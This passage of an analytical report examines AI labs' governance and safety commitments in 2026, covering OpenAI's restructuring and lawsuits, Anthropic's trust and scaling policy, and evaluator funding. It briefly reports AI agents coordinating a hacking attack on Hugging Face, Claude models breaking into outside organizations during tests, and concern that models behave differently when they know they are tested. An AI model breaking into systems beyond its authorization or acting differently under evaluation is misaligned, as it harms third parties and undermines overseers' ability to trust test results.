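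The update also describes a more gradual weakening of OpenAI's safety commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI's older policy commits it to outside testing and covers models it uses internally, while the new one says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input and mostly covers models it releases. OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer policy, so that policy has firmer legal backing than the older one, even though its commitments are weaker.

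As of September 2026, some of the promised oversight had not yet appeared. There was no public sign that the safety committee had its own staff. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, but had not yet done so. It had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

### Whether legal pressure explains the pauses

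OpenAI's critics can argue that it slowed down in 2026 because it feared regulators, courts and bad publicity. The order of events supports this explanation better for some decisions than for others.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conduct | Pressure from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-May | Safety committee formally requests two delays | Regular meetings with the attorneys general |
| June 27 to July 7 | Testing continues despite warning signs | No public knowledge of the problem |
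| July 16 to 21 | OpenAI finds and admits its agents' role | Hugging Face discloses the attack and tells the police |
| August | Training pauses, then restarts | Heavy press coverage and outside inquiries |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Senate scrutiny, and California's investigation and subpoena |
| November 16 | OpenAI says California has singled it out | California sues |

California's lawsuit came too late to have caused any of the pauses, although OpenAI could have anticipated it. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) dates the state's formal investigation to September, so the investigation could have influenced the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but not the pauses in August. The safety committee's two delays came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't have been a response to it.

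OpenAI kept testing in early July, while the problem was private, and paused in August, after it became public. This timing fits the critics' explanation. But between those dates, OpenAI also learned that hundreds of its agents could coordinate an attack, which would worry a cautious company even if nobody else had found out. The dates alone therefore don't show how much the publicity or the new information contributed to the pause.

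The lawsuit turns the critics' claim about money into a legal accusation. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames the attack on a culture that prioritizes "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". His complaint names both the foundation and the company, and relies on state laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. Bonta sued even though California has a financial reason to go easy on AI companies, since investment in them helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus.

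California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its models, test them in secure environments, and give up any profits it made from risky practices. The fines may matter less than these measures. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, and AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta as counting 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the fines would total $200,000, but a court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements.

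OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its strengthened safeguards. No court has yet tested the state's allegations. If the case goes to trial, internal records could show whether managers paused training because of the danger, the lawyers or both.

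### What the verdict in Musk's suit decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit he had funded into a business, and had unjustly enriched themselves. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages to go to charitable purposes, Altman's removal from the board and a return to the old structure. OpenAI's lawyers said that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk now owned a rival and was trying to damage a competitor.

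On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims. For Musk to have sued in time, any harm to him had to have happened after a cutoff date, which ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim. The jurors found that it had happened earlier.

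The court therefore didn't decide whether the founders had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it or whether anyone had been unjustly enriched. Murray and Andhov think the case shows how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Mission drift makes this particularly hard because it is gradual. A donor has little to show a jury after the first small change, and may miss the deadline for suing by waiting until the change is obvious.

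Musk said he would appeal. Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that the judge suggested Musk would struggle, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The appeal that his company xAI pursued that summer was in a separate case about trade secrets.

### The delayed stock listing

The verdict removed an obstacle to OpenAI's stock market listing, but OpenAI has since postponed it. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that Altman told Fortune the company wouldn't rush to go public. If a company gave up billions of dollars to protect its safety work, that would be strong evidence against erosion.

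But OpenAI was leaning toward a delay before the Hugging Face incident. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), published in June, cites a New York Times report that Altman refused to list below that valuation and that advisers were worried about weak technology stocks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027. It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors had shown less interest than it expected. Price and market conditions explain the delay at least as well as safety does.

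OpenAI still needs outside money. Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of about $13 billion, although the restructuring accounted for part of the loss. If a pause in training delays revenue, OpenAI has to raise more outside money to cover the difference.

### What OpenAI's history shows about need and erosion

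OpenAI's experience supports the claim that donations can't pay for an attempt to build AGI. It first sought donations, which came to a small fraction of what it later spent. But its need for capital depended on how it chose to pursue its mission. Under its charter, OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI, and helping others might have cost far less.

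OpenAI's need for capital also grew with its ambitions. In 2019 it wanted about $10 billion to build AGI. In 2025 Altman wrote that making OpenAI's services available to all of humanity required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. Much of that money would pay for serving customers. If widespread use of ChatGPT is itself part of the mission, almost any amount of capital can count as necessary for it.

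The strongest evidence of erosion is in OpenAI's legal documents. In 2019 they required the mission to come before profit in every decision. Since October 2025 that has applied only to decisions about safety and security, and OpenAI said it changed the structure to attract investors. Critics object that the new rule doesn't clearly cover decisions such as those about lobbying, which can greatly affect safety. OpenAI had planned to weaken the protections further, but two public officials stopped it. The case therefore supports the qualified claim that dependence on capital erodes protections for the mission unless someone outside the company can enforce them.

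OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. The committee's delays and the pauses in August count against the claim that commercial pressure always overrides safety, while the testing in early July suggests that it sometimes does, or that OpenAI was careless. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, so the failure wasn't unique to OpenAI's structure or investors. All three companies depend on commercial revenue, and no donor-funded developer has trained comparable models, so it isn't known whether one would have stopped the test on June 27.

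## Anthropic: safety commitments as the money grew, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic took investors' money from the start, so unlike OpenAI, it has no donor-funded period to compare with its later conduct. Its record can still show whether it kept its safety commitments as it raised more money.

Amazon and Google supplied most of the money that Anthropic raised in the year to May 2024, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixfold between March and November 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia became investors. The two companies agreed to invest up to $15 billion combined, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead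 of OpenAI* (2025).

*Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO* (2026) describes a larger funding round shortly before the company submitted its draft prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced the submission on June 1. The figures for the November listing come from NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

| Date | Money | Commitments and control |
|---|---|---|
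| 2021 to 2022 | First large round, $124 million | Founded as a public benefit corporation; holds back the first Claude |
| Mid-2023 to mid-2024 | $7 billion | Publishes its first scaling policy; later releases Claude 3 Opus |
| 2025 | Valuation rises from $61.5 billion to $350 billion | Supports California's SB 53 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion | Drops its pledge to pause; refuses to loosen limits on military use |
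| April to June 2026 | $65 billion, at a valuation near $1 trillion | The trust's directors gain a majority on the board, then lose it |
| August to November 2026 | $81.3 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a private sale of shares | Pauses some training and outside testing; gives founders 50.1 percent of general votes |

Anthropic loosened its promises about its own conduct over these years, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to gain power. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023, explains that the trust would at first elect one of five directors and later three, as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones, so raising money could strengthen this safeguard.

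The trust's directors became a majority on April 14, 2026, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted. The majority lasted about a month, until one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, leaving three trust directors and three others.

### Who elects the board

Anthropic created the trust because the public can't hold the directors of a public benefit corporation to the company's mission, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Anthropic wanted its directors to be accountable to someone other than shareholders for decisions with consequences far beyond the company.

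The trust is supposed to have five trustees, who choose their own successors. It holds a special Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, though the directors they choose could vote to.

The trust elects four of the seven directors on a full board. Accounts differ on who picks one of the other three. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports that common shareholders elect two of them and investors with preferred shares elect one. The common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the investors had apparently elected Yasmin Razavi. NPR reports that the founders effectively control all three seats.

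The two accounts describe different dates. The account by loops describes the company before its listing, when investors still had their own board seat. In its filing, Anthropic created a Class F share for the founders, with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't elect. The filing's cover describes no class of shares that lets outside investors fill a seat on their own. Since the listing, the founders have therefore decided who holds the seventh seat, even if they choose to keep an investor in it.

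Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. If they can't agree, the share votes in proportion to all the other votes, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Anthropic added the share to the prospectus after the first draft and set no expiry date.

Supervoting shares would help Anthropic's founders resist pressure from outside shareholders, but they wouldn't protect the company's mission if the founders themselves departed from it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Amodei owns only about 2 percent of the company. Without the shares, investors who wanted faster releases could easily outvote him.

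According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most founders have left and their special share is gone, which will make it harder to replace the whole board quickly. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, but he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. The backgrounds of Anthropic's directors in October 2026 support his view. Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell served in Donald Trump's first White House.

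### How the trust can be dissolved

For years, critics worried that investors could abolish the trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything they disliked. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

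Investors can no longer dissolve the trust alone. NPR reports that doing so requires the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can block it.

The seven founders could dissolve the trust on their own if their 50.1 percent counts toward the shareholders' majority. Otherwise they would need outside support. Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust, and Mowshowitz also thinks the founders could overrule it with the employees. Their readings suggest that the founders need employees' votes. Anthropic has created a separate class of shares for employees that carries votes only on a limited set of matters.

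Either way, the founders are the people the trust would most likely have to restrain, because they run the company.

### Who would win a dispute over delaying a model

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model, its safety researchers want two more months of tests, and a rival is about to release something similar. Whether Anthropic delays the release depends on who supports the delay and who opposes it.

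| Who wants to wait | Who wants to release | Likely result under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The founders and the trust's directors | Outside shareholders | Delay, because shareholders can sell but can't outvote them |
| All four of the trust's directors | The other three directors | Delay, unless the founders get the trust dissolved or change a director's mind |
| Three of the trust's directors, with the fourth seat empty | The other three directors, including the chief executive | Release, if the chief executive breaks the tie |
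| The trustees | The directors they elected | Delay, if the trustees replace enough directors in time |
| Only the safety researchers | The whole board | Release |

The hardest case is a four-to-three vote against the founders. The founders could try to dissolve the trust, but all of them would have to agree, and organizing a shareholder vote might take longer than the delay. They could also threaten to leave, and many employees might follow. A similar threat by OpenAI's staff helped reverse Altman's dismissal. It would be easiest to persuade one of the trust's four directors, since one changed vote would be enough.

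After Altman's dismissal, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't. That would have reassured anyone worried about a sudden dismissal, but a board that can't act suddenly may also find it harder to stop its chief executive.

By early October 2026, the trust had left Jay Kreps's board seat vacant for about five months, and so had lost its majority without anyone overruling it. The company charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the vacancy could decide the dispute without any change to the rules.

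Researchers who couldn't convince the founders would need to take their concerns to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the trust. The committee lets the trust's directors hear about a problem before a release. But they would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is, and the researchers asking for more time might be the only ones who think the problem matters.

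### What Anthropic no longer promises

Critics say Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would sell only second-best models. Abandoning that position is the earliest of its alleged retreats. Its published statements about not speeding up the field didn't commit it to staying behind its competitors.

The claim that Anthropic broke its word is weak without a written promise, but the company's position has clearly changed. Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that, after the White House accord in September 2026, the company commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the comment could have been handled better but stood by his view that the race to the top works much better from the frontier.

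He may well have learned it from experience. The view also suits a company that needs the best model to keep its customers, so the change doesn't show whether experience or commercial interest mattered more.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is easier to judge because both versions are in writing. The new version, effective February 24, 2026, dropped the original commitment to pause training if safety procedures fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy instead relies on roadmaps for improving safety and reports on its models' risks.

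This exception is large. The new policy no longer requires a pause in a close race, which is when the old pledge was most valuable. A company in a close race is under the most pressure to cut corners, and it can pause less easily than a company with a comfortable lead.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, defended the change by pointing to competitors, and Amodei says the company needed the flexibility. There is a reasonable case for both. If a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead, keeping the pledge could make the world less safe. A company that expects to break a promise should also say so in advance.

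But Anthropic also had determined competitors in 2023, when it made the pledge, so their existence alone can't explain why it later withdrew the pledge. Anthropic may have learned that rivals wouldn't make equally strict promises, or it may have found that a pause had become much more expensive. It raised $30 billion in the same month as the rewrite, which suggests that money may have influenced the decision, though no investor is known to have asked for the change. Even if competition was the cause, money still played a part, because the company needs so much of it mainly to compete.

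Calvin also complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker safety framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules for models it uses internally. OpenAI's May 2026 framework also mostly covers released models. If Calvin is right that Anthropic went first, OpenAI may have followed it toward weaker rules, although both companies were probably responding to the same California law.

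### The refusal to loosen military limits

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove its limits on military use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which can keep a supplier's products out of military work. On August 27, 2026, a federal court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

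The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. The company announced its agreement with the department in July 2025 and valued it at up to $200 million. Legal 500 gives Anthropic's revenue as $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so the contract was worth less than two days of sales at that rate.

The designation put much more at risk, because companies that also work for the military might have stopped using Claude. Losing a tenth of its second-quarter sales this way would have cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion. But revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. Some customers may have left, but their loss was small compared with the growth.

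Commercial motives don't explain the refusal very well. They may have contributed, since a public stand against surveillance can attract customers and recruits. But Anthropic couldn't have known that it would win in court or that its sales would grow so fast, and giving way quietly would have been safer for the business. The refusal is probably the best evidence that Anthropic will keep a commitment when a powerful customer objects.

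It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would slow down. Limits on how a customer uses a model don't delay the next model, so the company could refuse the military and still race other developers.

### Pauses and a delayed model

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from August 31, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused for several weeks its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organizations during tests. Halting such tests prevented more break-ins but also meant that outsiders learned less about what the models could do.

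The pause's direct cost was probably modest. Anthropic spent about $1.5 billion a month on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If the pause left a tenth of that capacity idle for a month, it wasted about $150 million. That estimate may be too high, since the company could have used the chips for other work.

A pause costs much more if it delays a product. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which is about 13 percent a month if growth was steady. If a later release had delayed all of that growth by a month, revenue for the quarter would have been about $2 billion lower. This estimate is high because existing models would have brought in some new business anyway.

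Commercial motives can explain this pause fairly well. Break-ins invite lawsuits and frighten customers, and another one shortly before the stock market listing could have cost Anthropic more money than a few weeks of slower training. The company was clearly sensitive about the incidents. It wrote to Congress that they were best understood as the result of misconfigured tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the letter back. A company worried only about safety might have paused too, so the pause is not evidence for one motive over the other.

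Anthropic's prospectus also describes a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Based on the company's growth figures, each month by which this delayed the release could have cost up to $2 billion in quarterly revenue. The cost could be far lower if Anthropic used the time to improve its older models. The delay also protected the company's property, since a thief who copied the model could sell it or use it to compete with Anthropic. Even a company with no interest in safety would want good security before it built something so valuable.

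Amodei also lists delaying the release of the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China among the decisions that were good for safety and expensive for the company. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways not obvious to the public. Suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was also expensive, but the government ordered it, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would choose.

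### Staff wealth and the share price

Anthropic's staff were becoming wealthy before the listing. In May 2025, The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that employees with at least two years' service could sell the company up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each.

The sums are now much larger. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who each hold more than $20 billion, the average for everyone else is no more than about $17 million. Many newer employees presumably have far less.

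Tallarita told NPR that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to pressure the company. He thinks employees' own financial stakes could also influence how they approach such decisions. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the new wealth to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depended on the later share price. A 10 percent fall in that price would reduce the average holding by between $1.7 million and $4.4 million on paper. Few employees would need that money, but people can get used to wealth quickly and mind losing some of it.

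Shareholders can't force a release by voting, because the founders outvote them. They are more likely to influence the company through its staff. If the share price fell during a long pause, employees would lose money, and the founders may need their votes to dissolve the trust that wanted the pause. An employee class of shares could also protect the trust, if staff who joined because of safety refused to help the founders dissolve it. Nobody knows how employees would vote, and it could depend on how long the pause had lasted.

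Anthropic has tried to prepare investors for costly decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in the filing that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with financial interests and lower the value of its shares. Such a warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them, but it doesn't stop them from selling.

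### Amodei's promise at the listing

On November 19, 2026, before ringing the Nasdaq's opening bell, Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added, and argued that the money from the listing would strengthen the company's resolve.

The promise seems to conflict with the prospectus as Mowshowitz read it, since he took it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He also thought the company was using the document to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

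These positions may be compatible. Anthropic could hold back a model it considers unsafe, yet refuse to slow down just to give governments and researchers more time. Amodei's promise covers the first decision, while his proposal for pacing the industry is mostly about the second.

Amodei's promise to take as long as safety requires is harder to reconcile with the policy Anthropic adopted in February. If unconditional, the promise would apply even in a close race, where the written policy no longer requires a pause. Anthropic could resolve the conflict by adding the promise to the policy. Until it does, people who want a release can cite the policy against employees and directors who cite Amodei's speech to argue for a delay.

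### What would count as a clear test

None of the decisions described above separates Anthropic's concern for safety from its other interests. A clear test would require a finished model that customers want but that mainly endangers other people, such as one that might help someone make a biological weapon.

A rival would also need a comparable model on sale or close to release. Anthropic would give up less by holding back while comfortably ahead, and its policy already treats that situation differently. The delay should not be the result of a government order, lawsuit or chip shortage. Anthropic would have to publish the reason at the time, preferably with enough evidence for an independent evaluator to check it.

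The delay should be long enough to cause a serious financial loss. Three months of lost growth at the third quarter's rate would reduce that quarter's revenue by about $5 billion. If Anthropic accepted such a loss and kept to its decision while its share price fell, the claim that commercial dependence always overrides safety commitments would be very hard to defend. If the trust's directors forced the delay against the founders' wishes and the trust survived, that would be even stronger evidence that the structure works, though weaker evidence of the founders' commitment.

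Anthropic would fail the test if it released the model against the advice of its own safety staff and used the rival's progress as the reason. Dissolving the trust during such a dispute would be an obvious failure. Leaving one of the trust's board seats empty until the chief executive had broken the tie would be a less obvious one. Outsiders can check for an empty seat long before any dispute becomes public, because a listed company has to disclose who sits on its board.

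## Whether independent evaluators and nonprofits stay independent of their funders

If Anthropic said it was delaying a model for safety reasons, an outside evaluator could check whether the danger was real. The check would be of little use if the evaluator depended too heavily on the company to contradict it. Most evaluators are nonprofits without shareholders, but they still need money from donors or customers, and access from developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor would lose business after a report that made a company look bad.

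### Who pays the evaluators

METR accepts no compensation from developers for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It used to be more flexible about those donations. Barnes once wrote that METR would consider them if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

METR relies on many donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute also supports it. With so many supporters, METR could probably keep operating if it offended one and lost its support.

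METR's rules don't cover free model access from developers. Barnes listed this access among METR's conflicting incentives, and wrote that several developers provided it for research even when METR wasn't evaluating their models. A developer that disliked a report could withdraw this access, and METR would then have to pay for it or do less work.

The rules also allow gifts from people who own shares in AI companies but don't work for them, even though these people may have the most money at stake. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded. Anthropic's 2021 announcement of its first large funding round names Tallinn as the lead investor and Eric Schmidt as a participant. So METR would turn down $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic but accept far more from philanthropies linked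 to the company's early investors. There is no sign that either man has tried to influence METR's findings, and Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, started in 2023 with help from Coefficient Giving. In November 2026 it agreed to examine OpenAI's models from inside the company, using compute and tools that OpenAI provides. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

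This gives OpenAI considerable control over one kind of evidence. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cut a test short. If no document shows this and OpenAI won't confirm it, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

TechCrunch's *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (2025) reports that Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the funding for Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities and security. Sequoia has also invested in OpenAI, which uses Irregular's tests. An evaluator backed by venture capital has to grow, and it has only a few frontier developers to sell to. Vals AI, another for-profit evaluator, raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year, according to CNBC.

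Nonprofits can also work for developers. Epoch AI's public list of funded projects includes model evaluations for xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic, so readers can take those relationships into account.

### What evaluators say about companies they depend on

METR has criticized Anthropic's risk reports several times without losing access. It first reviewed one in October 2025, a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2025). METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about whether its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

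The next review covered a report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR found the risk low but worried that Anthropic's tests were less reliable if the model knew it was being tested, and that some bad behavior might have gone undetected.

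Anthropic then revised the report. METR published a separate review of each version, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. METR did much the same in May 2026 for a report on automated AI research. Publishing both reviews makes it harder for a company to negotiate criticism away in private, because readers can see what the evaluator thought before the changes.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR more access than ever. Five days later METR published a review of the company's August risk report. The review, as Mowshowitz puts it in a heading, questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. So METR has criticized Anthropic's methods without losing its access. It would be a much harder test if METR concluded that the risk was high and that Anthropic should stop.

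METR's donors could also bias it the other way, because many of them give out of worry about AI and might give less if METR kept finding little to worry about. METR's record is evidence against this too. It has agreed that risks at Anthropic were low, and one of its experiments found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them.

The Hugging Face inquiry is a clearer example of how dependence can affect a report. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it needed OpenAI's permission to investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and Redwood planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The investigators flagged gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

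They then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, but that their choices in drafting, editing and redacting reflected a concern that developers might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. The concern is reasonable, since evaluators find out very little if developers don't invite them. But it means that OpenAI's freedom to refuse the next inquiry influenced this one, even though OpenAI did not pay them.

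In 2026, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three real organizations during cybersecurity tests that involved Irregular. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on July 30 and said it planned to work with METR on an independent review. The public learned about the break-ins from the developer, which had an interest in how people understood them. If a testing company in Irregular's position spoke publicly, it could lose a customer and draw attention to mistakes in its own test. Its contract may also prevent it from speaking. Reuters saw one that bars an evaluator from publishing a developer's confidential information without consent.

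An evaluator that helped run a failed test shouldn't judge what went wrong, no matter who pays it. Anthropic addressed this by bringing in METR, though it was again choosing its own evaluator.

### A few large donors

An evaluator that refuses developers' money needs other donors, and AI safety has few large ones. The biggest is Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A group that Coefficient turns down may struggle to raise the money elsewhere. Smaller donors may also be hard to persuade, since they could reasonably assume that Coefficient had looked closely and found a problem.

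Coefficient has several ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in the company's 2021 round. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient's predecessor, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A rejected applicant has a reason to suspect the funder, and Coefficient may doubt that protests work. But outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right when the same few people have ties to both organizations. Transformer's reporting has a similar problem, since the publication discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

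Relying on one fortune is risky even when the funder has no bad motives toward the groups it supports. In 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed because of fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The Future Fund, which distributed his money, could no longer pay the grants it had promised, and some groups had to return money they had already received.

### Donations from AI fortunes

Anthropic's seven founders have each promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion. After the company's listing, each founder held more than $20 billion, so the pledges are now worth at least $112 billion, about 28 times everything Coefficient had given by early 2026. If 1 percent of the pledged money went to organizations that examine AI companies, they would receive more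 than 15 times the $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months.

More funding is coming from the companies themselves. Amodei lists a contribution of 5 percent in stock to a public benefit fund among Anthropic's recent sacrifices. If that means 5 percent of the company, it would be worth $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, plans to spend $25 billion on health and "AI resilience", according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, compares resilience to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. Resilience work is useful, but it protects society from AI systems in general and may not involve scrutiny of OpenAI.

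People who welcome this money point out that safety groups have been short of funds, and that thousands of employees giving separately would reduce the field's reliance on Coefficient. Some of those employees joined Anthropic because they worried about AI, and they know better than most donors which questions nobody is studying. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, notes that the employees earned their shares legitimately, so a court wouldn't take their gifts back as it did after FTX.

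Critics expect the donors to avoid funding groups that threaten the source of their wealth. One commenter quoted by Transformer predicts they will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Their giving could make the field friendlier to the companies even if they never interfered with anyone's findings and each grant was sensible on its own. If they gave generously to groups that help developers build AI more safely and nothing to groups that want the developers to stop, the first kind would grow and the second would shrink.

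Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy says that outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing. A nonprofit that depends on those donations would be hurt financially if Anthropic's share price fell, even though it owns no shares.

The simplest way for an evaluator to stay independent is to refuse employees' gifts, as METR does, but this may become harder as the money passes through intermediaries. METR receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which Transformer expects to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving. METR's rule covers donations made "by or at the direction of" such employees, which arguably excludes money from someone who contributes to a general pool and has no say over its grants. Such a pool protects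 the evaluator from any single donor's displeasure, but it doesn't help if most contributors hold the same stock.

The new money's effect on the field's independence probably depends on who decides where it goes. A donor who irrevocably gave Anthropic shares to an endowment whose managers have no ties to the company would keep little influence, especially if the managers sold the shares. Organizations that relied on annual grants from people still working at Anthropic would risk losing that funding every year.

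### Pollution audits, drug trials and bond ratings

The best evidence that payment affects what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's environmental regulator. For about half of them, picked at random, the researchers changed the rules:

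- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool.
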